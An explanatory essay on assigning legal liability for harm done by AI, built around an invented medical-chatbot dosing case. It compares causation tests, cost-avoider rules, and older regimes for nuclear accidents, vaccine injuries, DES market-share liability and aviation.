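# Simple rules or accurate causes: assigning responsibility for harm done by AI

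## How courts decide who pays, and what a simple rule saves

Liability law sets out when a person who suffers harm can make someone else pay for it. Most of it belongs to tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. Liability for harm done by AI is hard to assign because so many people and firms shape what a system does. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls this the problem of "many hands". Courts can investigate what each person or firm contributed to a given harm, or lawmakers can fix in advance who pays and spare the courts most of the investigation.

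In an invented case, a clinic offers its patients a chatbot that runs on a general-purpose language model. The company that trained the model is the developer. A second company then fine-tuned it for medicine by training it further on a smaller set of medical texts, including a few leaflets that gave a wrong dosing schedule. The clinic is the deployer, the company that puts the model to use. It wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's message, and included the line "always give a specific dose" to reduce phone calls. A patient who takes a drug once a week asks the chatbot how to catch up on three missed weeks before a flight. The chatbot recommends a daily dose, and the patient follows the advice and dies.

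This kind of supply chain is ordinary. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that firms frequently adapt general-purpose models to particular fields. The patient's family now wants compensation, and what they must prove depends on the kind of liability they invoke.

### Carelessness, strict liability and defective products

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The family would have to show, for instance, that the clinic was careless to demand a specific dose every time, and that this caused the death. Under a well-known economic reading of "reasonable care" from the American judge Learned Hand, a party is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is lower than P × L, where P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of an accident and L is the loss. Suppose a filter that blocks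 dangerous doses costs the clinic $40,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a death by one percentage point, and the court values a death at $10 million. The filter averts $100,000 of expected harm a year for $40,000, so a clinic without one is negligent. A court has to establish each of those numbers from testimony, and for a language model, experts are likely to disagree most about P.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The family does not have to argue about filters, but must still prove causation. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises the economist Mario Rizzo's argument for such a rule. He argued that judges in a changing economy lack the information to compare costs and benefits finely, and that a rule that relieves them of this task makes the law more certain. Strict liability also affects how much of an activity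 goes on. If a clinic must pay for every death it causes, it has a financial reason to consider whether a chatbot should answer dosing questions at all. It has no such reason under negligence, because a clinic that has met the standard of care pays nothing for the deaths that still occur.

Product liability makes makers and sellers answer for harm from defective products. Despite its reputation for strictness, it is less strict than it once was. According to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the 1998 Third Restatement of Torts (guidance for judges from the American Law Institute, which courts often treat almost as statute) switched design defects to a "risk-utility" test that resembles negligence. Most complaints about a model would concern its design, so a family that calls the medical model a defective product will probably end up arguing about reasonable precautions, as it would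 in a negligence case. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) doubt that any single regime suits AI. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the application and the harm.

### What counts as a cause

The family must prove causation under each of these headings. Anglo-American courts ask first whether the defendant's conduct was a cause in fact, and then whether it was a "proximate" cause, meaning one close enough to the harm for the law to count it.

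To decide cause in fact, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did. Without the clinic's instruction, the chatbot would probably have told the patient to phone. Without the bad leaflets, it would have given the right schedule. There would have been no model without the developer, and no answer without the patient's odd question. Everyone involved, including the patient, is therefore a but-for cause, so the test doesn't rule anyone out.

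It is also hard to judge what would probably have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a sailor who drowns after someone has destroyed the ship's life preserver. A court would have to judge whether anyone would have thrown it in time, and far enough. The court must also decide what to imagine in place of the conduct it removes. If it removes the clinic's line, the prompt might have a gap, a warning, or whatever a competent clinic would have written, and the chatbot might respond differently to each. An engineer can sometimes replay a chatbot conversation, unlike a sailor's last minutes, but only after someone has decided what to put in place of the deleted line.

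The but-for test gives the wrong answer when there are two causes and each is sufficient alone. This would happen in the example if the clinic, through a typing error, had put the same wrong schedule into its system prompt, and either mistake alone would have produced the fatal advice. The patient would still have died if only the prompt or only the leaflets had been corrected, so under the but-for test neither firm caused the death. American courts faced this problem a century ago in railway cases where two fires merged and destroyed someone's property, and they held the defendants liable. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, calls the but-for result in such cases absurd.

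Wright's own test is called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition contributed to a result if and only if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually existed and was sufficient for the result, but would not have been sufficient without it. In the clinic case, the bad leaflets, the model that learned from them, the patient's question and the absence of a filter are together enough to produce the death, even without the clinic's typing error. Without the leaflets, the rest of that set is not enough, so the leaflets are a cause. A matching set built around the typing error makes the clinic a cause too. Porter and colleagues adopt the same test for AI and apply it to an imagined collision between an autonomous ship and a crewed vessel, in which the omissions of several actors all count as causes.

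The test also works when each contribution is tiny. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case that Wright discusses, twenty-six mill owners each discharged a trivial amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made the plaintiff's land useless. No single mill was necessary or sufficient for the stench. But suppose any twenty mills would have been enough, but no fewer. Then each mill is necessary to every sufficient set of twenty it belongs to, so all twenty-six are causes.

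Training data can closely resemble that creek. If 200 web pages repeat a wrong schedule and 150 would have been enough to teach it to the model, everyone who wrote one of those pages is a cause of the patient's death. That seems to describe what happened correctly, but it doesn't help a court much, because the test counts nearly everyone as a cause and doesn't measure how much each person contributed.

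The NESS test can still exclude someone, but proving the facts may be expensive. If the clinic's typed schedule overrode whatever the model had learned, the leaflets had no effect, like a second fire that arrives after the house has already burned, and only the clinic is a cause. Whether the two mistakes reinforced each other or one displaced the other depends on what happened inside the model, and the family would need expensive experts to establish that. *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright, 2021) reports that academics generally accept NESS and that courts increasingly do once they hear of it. An older alternative in American law is to ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as circular and vague.

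Courts must therefore narrow the list through proximate cause, the legal limit on which factual causes count, and they usually set that limit by foreseeability. A firm that sells medical models can surely foresee a question about missed doses, but it is harder to say whether the developer of a general-purpose model should have foreseen this one. Deliberate wrongdoing by a later person often breaks the chain of causation. If a relative had coaxed a lethal schedule out of the chatbot in order to kill the patient, the firms would have a strong defence. Beyond such patterns the doctrine is loose. Courts call causes too remote, indirect, freakish or coincidental as if these words were interchangeable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in the decided cases they are not. Lawyers advising the clinic before it launched its chatbot could therefore tell it very little about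 where a judge would draw the line.

### The party who can prevent the harm most cheaply

A family's lawyer, an insurer and a judge would all like a rule with better *administrability*, meaning one that courts, insurers and the parties can apply cheaply, quickly and predictably. This goal competes with *causal accuracy*, which is how closely an assignment of responsibility matches what each party's conduct contributed to the harm. Economists have argued for each.

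The best-known argument for a simple rule comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who proposed putting the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at least cost. In the original clinic case, before the typing error, suppose the fine-tuning firm could have caught the bad leaflets with a $5,000 check, while the clinic would have needed a $40,000 filter. The fine-tuning firm is then the cheapest cost avoider, and it will run the check if it expects to pay for deaths. A negligence rule does not reliably produce this result, because a court can find the clinic careless for skipping a worthwhile filter without asking whether someone upstream could have prevented the harm for an eighth of the price.

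Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned this into a test for courts and contrasted it with the Hand formula. A judge would look for the party in the best position to weigh the costs of accidents against the costs of avoiding them and to act on the result, rather than do the weighing in court. This spares the parties from having to prove B, P or L at trial, because the party who pays has every reason to estimate them privately beforehand.

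Applying Calabresi's principle still requires picking the right party, and people who accept the principle disagree about who that is when AI causes harm. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that the most visible human, such as the physician or the loan officer, often looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has no real control over the risk. Segal would put liability on whoever can best observe and govern the risk across the whole system, judging this by control of the training data, the model's architecture and the monitoring. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses the same principle to argue against making AI providers liable when their users break securities laws, because providers are unlikely to be able to prevent violations most cheaply. Both could be right, since a firm that corrects a dosing table corrects it for every clinic at once, while a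 provider has no comparable way to see what a trader intends.

The answer can also change over time. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a physician, who decides whether to use an AI system and whether to spend effort checking its answer, and a developer who decides how much to invest in accuracy, which the expert can't observe. If the expert is liable, she has the right incentives to check, but the developer has no reason to improve the system. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the expert checks less and may use the system partly to pass on the liability. Making the expert liable is better only where her checking is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough not to need her checking, the developer should pay. In between, better technology can make matters worse because experts stop checking while it is still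 worthwhile. The model has only one developer and one expert, so it doesn't settle the clinic case with its three firms, but it suggests that a statute that makes the clinic pay could be sensible when it passes and wrong a few years later.

### Deciding before the accident or after it

The cost of using a rule depends on more than its simplicity. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) classifies laws by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a *rule* requires before people act, as in "The clinic pays for any overdose its chatbot recommends." A *standard*, such as "each firm must take reasonable care," leaves a court to decide at trial what the law required. This distinction is separate from how detailed a law is. Tax codes, for example, consist of rules but are complex.

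Rules cost more to write but less to apply, so they save money when the same situation keeps recurring. If medical chatbots make thousands of similar dosing errors, deciding once who is liable is cheaper than trying each case. If every accident is different, lawmakers waste effort writing rules for situations that never arise. Trials are also a poor way to learn what the law should be. Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, observes that the parties can spend more on one case than it would cost to do a substantial empirical study of many such situations, and a settlement may provide no information for the next judge.

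A simple rule can also improve how people behave before any trial. In Kaplow's example, a dry cleaner can look up a rule on how to dispose of hazardous fluids, but under a standard has to guess what a court will later consider proper. More dry cleaners may therefore do the right thing under the rule, even if a court applying the standard would have made a wiser judgment.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes a federal compensation scheme for some kinds of AI, like workers' compensation, with benefits set by a schedule. For financial and legal AI, Logue prefers existing tort and fiduciary law, partly because the developer or the adviser may well be the cheapest cost avoider in those cases, meaning the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

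### When accuracy changes behaviour

Causal accuracy is attractive because if each firm pays for the harm it contributed, each has a reason to contribute less. But according to Kaplow, trial outcomes can influence what people do only if people can anticipate them when they act.

He applies the point to the size of damages. Suppose a careless driver is equally likely to cause a loss of $2 million or $18 million and can't tell which. If courts always award the average, the driver expects to pay $10 million per accident. The expected payment is the same if courts measure each loss exactly, so exact measurement costs money without changing how the driver behaves. But some people can see the size of the loss in advance, such as a company deciding whether to break a contract with a customer it knows well. Exact damages then deter the breaches that do more harm than good and permit the others. Other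 people could learn the likely harm at some expense. They won't bother if the act is hugely profitable or hardly worth doing, so only those facing a close decision will pay for the information and act on it. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, reach the same conclusion, and add that accurate awards can prompt people who know little about a risk to study it before they act. That may be the more important effect for AI developers.

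The driver's case does not apply directly to the question of who is liable, which Kaplow treats separately. When courts get better at telling harmful conduct from harmless conduct, careless firms expect to pay more and careful ones less. A firm does not have to foresee how its own trial will end, only how its conduct changes the odds of being found liable.

Causal findings are much more valuable when other firms can anticipate and act on them. "The fine-tuning firm never compared its leaflets with the official schedule" tells every other fine-tuning firm what to check. "One particular leaflet contributed 11 percent, through an interaction with the word 'flight' in the question" might be true, but it would be hard to name anything that the next firm should do differently. The value of a finding also depends on whose conduct is examined. Kaplow expects people who repeatedly face the same legal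 question, with a lot at stake, to inform themselves before acting, and those who face it once for small stakes to remain ignorant. A developer with millions of users fits the first description and a small clinic is closer to the second, so a detailed inquiry into the developer's conduct probably improves safety more than an equally detailed inquiry into the clinic's.

Left to themselves, the parties will pursue more findings than are useful, because each gains from shifting a $10 million loss onto another whether or not the evidence will improve anyone's future conduct. Kaplow notes that litigants can have an excessive incentive to produce even truthful evidence, and that a tribunal might do better to commit to ignoring some of it.

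### What a wrong answer has to cost

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and cost. Suppose a full inquiry into a case like the clinic's costs $300,000 and places the loss on the right party 90 percent of the time, while a simple rule costs $20,000 and is right 70 percent of the time. Let E be the cost to society each time the wrong party bears the loss. The expected cost per case is $300,000 + 0.10E for the inquiry and $20,000 + 0.30E for the rule, so the inquiry is cheaper overall only if E exceeds $1.4 million.

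E is the further damage that comes from charging the wrong party. The firm that could have prevented the next death does nothing, and another firm spends money on precautions that hardly help or withdraws a useful service. E excludes the $10 million loss from the original death, which has already happened and which somebody will bear in any case. If charging the wrong party ten times leads to one additional death, E is about $1 million and the simple rule is better, but if it takes only five times, E is about $2 million and the inquiry is worth its cost.

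The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions do:

| Change to the example | Each misplaced loss must cost more than |
|---|---|
| None | $1.4 million |
| The inquiry costs $100,000 | $400,000 |
| The simple rule is right 50% of the time | $700,000 |
| The simple rule is right 85% of the time | $5.6 million |
| Correct findings change behaviour in only half of cases | $2.8 million |

Cheaper causal evidence would therefore matter a lot, and so would a better choice of whom the rule names. The arithmetic leaves out that the inquiry's mistakes are more or less scattered, while those of a simple rule all run in the same direction. If a rule always makes the clinic pay, fine-tuning firms pay too little in every case where they were the problem, and they will notice. But the clinic can also foresee that bias and try to do something about it before anyone dies.

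### Moving the loss by contract

Suppose the law makes the clinic pay, although the fine-tuning firm could prevent the death for $5,000. The clinic can pay somewhat more for the model in return for an indemnity, a promise by the firm to reimburse it. The firm then bears the loss, so it checks its leaflets. The right party takes care even though the court's $20,000 rule named the wrong one. Economists associate Ronald Coase with the argument that it matters much less whom the law names at the start if bargaining is easy. In the calculation, E shrinks and the simple rule looks better.

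In 2023 Microsoft announced that it would protect paying customers against copyright claims over material its AI software produces. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a pledge can attract users and commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement.

How well contracts can do this depends on what the parties can observe and what they can pay. De Chiara and colleagues cite a 2005 result by the economists Hay and Spier on harm that a product's users do to third parties. Making the users alone liable works as well as any rule could, provided that they can pay in full and everyone can observe how much the manufacturer invests in safety. A clinic cannot observe how thoroughly a developer tested its model, so it cannot reward good testing by paying a higher price. An indemnity avoids this problem because the developer pays for the harm regardless of what the clinic could observe.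 But it also gives the clinic less reason to check the chatbot's advice, and the developer cannot easily observe whether the clinic does so. An indemnity from a judgment-proof firm, one unable to pay the damages a court might award, also fails to shift the loss to that firm.

Unequal bargaining power can also leave the loss with the wrong party. A small clinic that buys access on standard terms may accept a contract in which the developer disclaims all liability, because otherwise it would have no chatbot. An indemnity also binds only those who agreed to it. The clinic never dealt with the people who wrote the two hundred web pages, and the patient never dealt with the developer or the fine-tuning firm, so if the law leaves a loss with the patient, the family has no earlier agreement that would let them pass it back up the chain.

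## Nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries and untraceable drugs: older regimes that gave up on exact causes

Three older liability regimes have been in place long enough to have a track record. The first covers nuclear accidents. People who live near a nuclear power station have no contract with its operator or with the firm that made its valves, so if the reactor leaks, no prior indemnity agreement will shift their losses to whoever could have prevented them. American and European lawmakers dealt with this problem in the 1950s by making one party pay for every accident. Congress made a similar choice for vaccine injuries in 1986. In 1980, California's Supreme Court found a different way to handle missing evidence, in a case where nobody could tell which company had made a harmful drug.

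### One payer for every reactor accident

A designer, a construction firm and hundreds of component makers all contribute to a nuclear power station. Channelling is a legal rule that places all liability for a kind of accident on one party, whoever else contributed. The Paris Convention of 1960, which covers mainly western European countries, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to countries worldwide, place it on the reactor's operator. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) explains how this works. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, and they claim only from the operator, in the country where the accident happened. The operator is liable even if a terrorist attack caused the accident. Under the 2004 revision of the Paris Convention, victims generally have ten years to claim for damage to property and thirty for injury. The operator must carry at least €700 million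 of cover, its government adds at least €500 million, and the member states together add €300 million.

The American law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, has nearly the same effect. Residents can sue anyone, including the maker of a valve, but the operator's insurance pays on behalf of whichever firm the court holds liable. Lawyers call this economic channelling. Liability under the Act is not always strict, because operators can argue that they took reasonable care unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence".

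The money comes in two layers. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must have $500 million of private insurance, at an average premium in 2025 of about $1.5 million. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns. With 95 reactors in the pool, the second layer can supply $15.0 billion, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the two layers together at $15.5 billion. A surcharge of up to 5 percent can add roughly $750 million, bringing the total to more than $16 billion. The industry owes nothing above that limit, and Congress decides whether to help.

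Suppose a careless operator's only reactor causes $16 billion of damage. Its insurer pays the first $500 million. The operator pays about $166 million, including the surcharge, or roughly 1 percent of the loss, and the owners of the other 94 reactors pay nearly all the rest. A well-run plant contributes as much as a badly run one. Liability therefore gives operators little direct incentive to be careful, and they have much more to fear from losing their licence and a plant worth billions.

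The pool does give operators a reason to watch each other. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit and grade every American plant. But the operators also feared tougher regulation, so it is hard to say how much the pool influenced their decision.

Three Mile Island remains the main test of the American scheme. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They made these payments quickly because everyone knew why the families had left. According to the NRC, insurers paid about $71 million in all, including litigation costs.

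About 2,000 residents sued over cancers and other diseases. In 1996 a federal judge ruled against them because their experts could not show that they had received large enough doses of radiation. The last litigation ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. Because of channelling, the residents did not have to argue about which firm was responsible, but they still had to prove that the radiation had made them ill.

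The Fukushima disaster of 2011 tested liability without a cap. Japanese law makes the operator liable for all the damage, and by 2023 the government expected compensation alone to reach about ¥9 trillion (some $60 billion), nearly four times the American fund. The operator, TEPCO, could not pay, so the state advanced the money and took control of the company. Removing a cap does little to change the incentives of a firm that could not pay for a disaster of that size anyway.

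### Suppliers without liability

If only the operator pays for an accident, the firms that design reactor parts have less reason to make them safe. After Fukushima, several thousand people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors. A Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016 because the law made only TEPCO, the plant's operator, liable. Tran reports that Germany and Austria opposed making only the operator liable when governments drafted the Paris Convention. They argued that the operator would carry more risk than it could handle and that negligent firms would escape liability.

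The usual reply is that the operator chooses its suppliers, can inspect their work and, unlike the residents, has a contract with them in which it can bargain for an indemnity. A 2010 Indian law gave operators a right to recover compensation from the supplier of defective equipment. Foreign reactor makers largely stayed away, and in December 2025 India's parliament passed a new law without that right. The suppliers evidently took the liability seriously, which suggests that it would have affected their conduct. But they chose to lose sales rather than accept a small chance of ruin, so India got few of the reactors that the rule would have made safer.

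In most countries, how careful suppliers are therefore depends heavily on regulators, who examine a design before anyone builds it. That examination is also an expensive inquiry into causes, carried out before an accident instead of after it. A country that copied the channelling without the regulator would avoid that expense but lose much of the pressure on suppliers to take care.

### A list of injuries in place of proof

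By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven several manufacturers out of the American market, and Congress feared shortages. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 took most of these cases away from the ordinary courts. As the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) explains, an injured person petitions the government for compensation, and special masters at the US Court of Federal Claims decide the case. People must go through this programme before they can sue a manufacturer for more than $1,000. The law also restricts what they can sue for afterwards, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that it bars any claim that a vaccine's design was defective.

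A petitioner can prove causation in the usual way or use the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists the injuries covered for each vaccine and when they must appear. *Vaccine Injury Compensation*, in the government's online edition of the rules (the eCFR), gives the current time limits as four hours for anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) after a measles vaccine and 3 to 42 days for Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder) after a flu vaccine. If the injury and timing match, the law presumes that the vaccine was the cause. This presumption of causation holds unless the government shows that something else was more likely than not to blame.

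The accuracy of the presumption depends on how often the injury occurs without the vaccine. Anaphylaxis within four hours of an injection is rarely a coincidence, but the cause of Guillain-Barré syndrome is less clear. American doctors see roughly 3,000 to 6,000 cases a year, so in any 40-day period one to two people in a million will develop it, vaccinated or not. US health officials estimate that flu vaccine causes one or two additional cases per million doses. The presumption is therefore probably right about half the time for this syndrome, and a special master could not do much better by examining the patient, because cases caused by the vaccine look like the others.

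Drawing up the Table takes causal research, but officials do it once for everyone. Congress's original version, still in the U.S. Code, allowed 24 hours for anaphylaxis to appear after a whooping cough vaccine. Health officials later cut that to four hours, which excludes more coincidences without making any individual case harder to decide. Kaplow expects rules to reduce work in this way when the same situation keeps recurring.

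### What the vaccine programme has paid

Since 1988 people have filed more than 30,000 petitions. According to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal health agency that runs the programme, the special masters and the court had decided 26,670 of them by August 2026, awarding compensation in 13,310 and dismissing 13,360. Total payments come to about $5.6 billion. Petitions filed between 2006 and 2024 led to roughly two awards per million doses.

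Few of those awards followed a ruling on causation. Of 11,050 awards for petitions filed in those years, the government conceded 36 percent, the court decided 5 percent, and the parties settled the other 59 percent with no finding that the vaccine had caused the injury. The share of such settlements seems to be falling. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) gives figures for June 2024 to November 2025, when settlements without a concession made up 48 percent of 1,452 awards. One likely reason is that in 2017 health officials added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections, and Guillain-Barré syndrome after flu vaccine, to the Table, and the government has less to dispute when an injury is listed there.

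The programme is not especially fast. A decision takes two to three years on average. Nor has it stayed cheap, as a calculation from HRSA's yearly accounts makes clear:

| Fiscal year | Awards paid | Average award | Lawyers' fees and costs as a share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 114 | $842,000 | 3% |
| 2025 | 1,037 | $138,000 | 31% |

The fund pays petitioners' lawyers even in many cases that fail, and the table excludes the salaries of the special masters and the government's own lawyers. Much of the change comes from the mix of claims. The programme added flu vaccine in 2005, and adults with injured shoulders replaced many of the severely disabled children among petitioners, but a modest claim still needs a lawyer and medical records. The law also still caps compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000, the same limit as in 1986, when that sum bought about three times as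 much.

COVID vaccines fall under a separate scheme for emergency products, which has had no such table for them. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) records that by June 2026 the scheme had found 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible. That is under 2 percent, compared with about 85 percent in Pearlman's figures for the older programme. The comparison overstates the effect of a table, because many COVID claimants never sent in the required medical records and the standard of proof is high. But it does show that not requiring proof of fault isn't enough to make a compensation fund generous or simple.

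### Who writes the list

Because a presumption is easy to apply, the power to change it is valuable. Insurance Journal's *RFK Allies Petition to Add More Than 300 Injuries* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Informed Consent Action Network, an anti-vaccine group allied with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., petitioned him to add more than 300 injuries to the 47 on the Table. Kennedy's department had already dismissed half of the commission that must review such changes, according to The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026), which also notes that courts could still review a new Table against the factual record.

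Autism shows how much depends on which injuries the list includes. Large studies have found no link with vaccines. Special masters rejected the claim in test cases in 2009 and 2010, and the programme then dismissed more than 4,000 petitions in two years. About one American child in 31 now has a diagnosis, and nearly all children receive vaccines, so a presumption that covered every diagnosis would make over 110,000 children from each year's births eligible for compensation. At the average 2025 award, compensating them would cost about $16 billion, nearly three times what the programme has paid out since it began.

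The programme's funding does not reward safer vaccines. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella costs them $2.25. A company that halved its rate of injuries would pay the same tax. Safety depends instead on licensing and on a system for reporting suspected injuries, which grew out of the same 1986 law. In 1999 those reports revealed that RotaShield, a new vaccine against rotavirus, could cause a dangerous blockage of the bowel in infants. Its manufacturer withdrew it within about a year of its launch. Statistical evidence was enough to protect other infants, without a court having to decide what had happened to any particular child.

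### Proposals to pool the cost of harm from AI

Several authors want to use similar arrangements for AI. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) argues that courts can usually trace harm to the choices of developers, deployers and users and divide liability accordingly. When a supply chain has too many contributors for that, Hilbert suggests either a tax like the one on vaccines, with presumptions of causation that a defendant can rebut, or compulsory pooled insurance like the nuclear industry's. He intends such a pool to complement fault-based liability, and it appeals to him because the vaccine fund already pays most of its awards without establishing the cause.

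That is true, but the vaccine fund can do so because somebody has measured the risks across millions of doses and because most injuries on the Table seldom occur by chance in the time allowed. Some harms from AI would fit a similar table. In the clinic example, it might include "overdose within 48 hours after a chatbot recommended that dose", and a match would hardly ever be a coincidence. Mental illness would fit badly. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which he converts to 630,000 people. Many of them would have been ill without a chatbot, and nobody knows how many. A presumption that a chatbot caused any psychosis that began soon after its use would resemble the proposal on autism more than the entry for anaphylaxis.

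A tax also needs a unit to apply to. A dose of a given vaccine carries much the same risk for most people, but a message to a chatbot may be about a recipe or a suicide plan. A flat charge would also ignore large differences between products. On one child safety test that Hilbert cites, scores for avoiding emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0 percent for Grok 4 to 90 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. If outsiders can measure such differences reliably, the charge could vary with them, which the vaccine tax has never done.

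Tran looks more closely at the nuclear model, in which private insurance pays first, then a shared fund, then governments. The first obstacle is defining an "AI incident", and the next is choosing which party will be liable. A nuclear operator is a large company with a fixed plant, while the firm that deploys a model may be a start-up, and Tran thinks finding the right party in such a scattered industry may be infeasible in practice. That seems too pessimistic for the largest developers. If six of them replaced the 95 reactors in the American pool, each would have to promise to pay $2.5 billion after a disaster, which is a lot of money but not absurd for companies of that size, though the clinic could not make such a promise.

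Another objection concerns public money. Governments back compensation for vaccine injuries because vaccination also protects unvaccinated people. Tran doubts that commercial AI is a public good in that sense and warns that a state guarantee would let companies keep their profits while the public covered their losses. According to Tran, few scholars support funds that the state underwrites in full. Logue proposes a related but less ambitious scheme for some kinds of AI, modelled on workers' compensation.

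### Paying by share of sales

From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. Some daughters of the women who took it later developed a rare cancer or abnormal tissue. About 200 companies had made the drug, often from an identical formula, and by the time the daughters fell ill, the pharmacies' records were gone. Judith Sindell, one of the daughters, could offer evidence that DES had harmed her, but she could not show which company had made the DES her mother took.

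California already had a rule for a smaller version of this problem, from *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters had fired carelessly in the same direction, and one pellet struck a third man in the eye. The court held both liable unless one could prove that the pellet wasn't his. Applying this rule to 200 drug companies would have been much less fair, since any one of them had probably not supplied the pills.

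In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) the court therefore divided the damages by sales. If the plaintiff sued companies with a substantial combined share of the market, each would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its own market share, unless it proved it had not made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born. A later California decision confirmed that no company had to cover an absent company's share, so a victim who sued the makers of 90 percent of the drug would recover 90 percent of her loss.

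Most of the companies that pay for a particular injury under this rule did not cause it, but over many cases each company's total comes close to the harm it did cause. Suppose DES injured 1,000 women, each with a loss of $1 million, and one company sold a fifth of the pills. With perfect pharmacy records, it would pay in full for about 200 women, or $200 million. Under *Sindell* it pays a fifth of the damages to all 1,000, which also comes to $200 million. The company can foresee this total when it decides how carefully to test the drug, so it still has an incentive to take care even though nobody finds out which women took its pills.

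Dividing liability by sales matches the harm each company caused only if every company's pills were equally dangerous. If a company with a fifth of the sales had made pills twice as harmful as the others, it would have caused about a third of the injuries but paid for only a fifth. Mainly for this reason, courts rarely applied the rule to products other than DES. Asbestos products differed in how many fibres they released, and in *Goldman v. Johns-Manville* (1987) the Ohio Supreme Court refused to divide liability for them by sales. Pennsylvania's highest court refused to do so for lead paint in 1997, because manufacturers had used different lead compounds over a century and nobody could say when the paint in a particular house had been applied. New York's highest court refused for handguns in 2001. Some state courts rejected the rule even for DES, because they would not make a company pay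 without evidence that it had harmed the plaintiff.

In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), by contrast, New York's highest court based each DES maker's share of liability on its national sales, and made a company pay even if it could prove that it hadn't made the pills the mother took. The judges were charging each company for the total risk it had created, and excusing it from individual cases would have made its total payments too low. This approach is more consistent than California's, but harder to reconcile with the ordinary belief that people should pay for what they did.

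Market-share liability had its most important success outside medicine in a case about MTBE, a petrol additive that leaked into groundwater. Supplies from many refineries had mixed in the same pipelines and tanks, so the chemical was uniform and could not be traced to its source. In 2015 New Hampshire's Supreme Court upheld a verdict that made ExxonMobil pay $236 million, about 29 percent of the state's damages, based on its share of the market.

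### Accident investigators who stay out of court

Aviation investigators still look for the exact causes of accidents, but deciding who pays is a separate process. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, an international standard for civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes what it considers the probable cause. A federal statute bars the use of any part of the Board's report on an accident as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Under the Board's regulations, this ban covers only the report that contains its analysis and finding of probable cause. Lawyers can still use the investigators' separate factual reports, which include measurements and transcripts. Investigators can testify about what they saw in the wreckage,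 but not about who was at fault.

The arrangement helps the Board get information. The Board invites the airline and the manufacturers to send engineers to work on the investigation, because they know the aircraft best, and it keeps out lawyers and insurers. The airline and manufacturers have an interest in the result, and RAND researchers warned in 2000 that this could compromise the Board's independence. These companies would be even more guarded if a jury were going to read the Board's conclusions. The families' lawyers get facts that were expensive to collect, at public expense, and have to pay only for their own experts to interpret them.

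Compensation on international flights follows a much simpler rule. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, if a passenger is killed or injured in an accident on board, the airline must pay proven damages up to a limit of roughly $200,000, however careful it was. It can avoid paying more than that by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely at fault. The airline can then try to recover what it paid from a manufacturer or a maintenance firm, and the passenger or family doesn't have to wait for the result.

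An investigator who does not have to apportion damages can also name several causes without weighing them against each other. In 1996 a fire in the cargo hold of a ValuJet airliner brought it down in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a maintenance contractor had packed and labelled oxygen generators improperly, that ValuJet had failed to supervise the contractor, and that the Federal Aviation Administration had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in holds of that type. The Board did not assign any of them a percentage of the blame. In 1998 the Administration ordered airlines to install both systems within three years.

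## Strict liability for developers of frontier models

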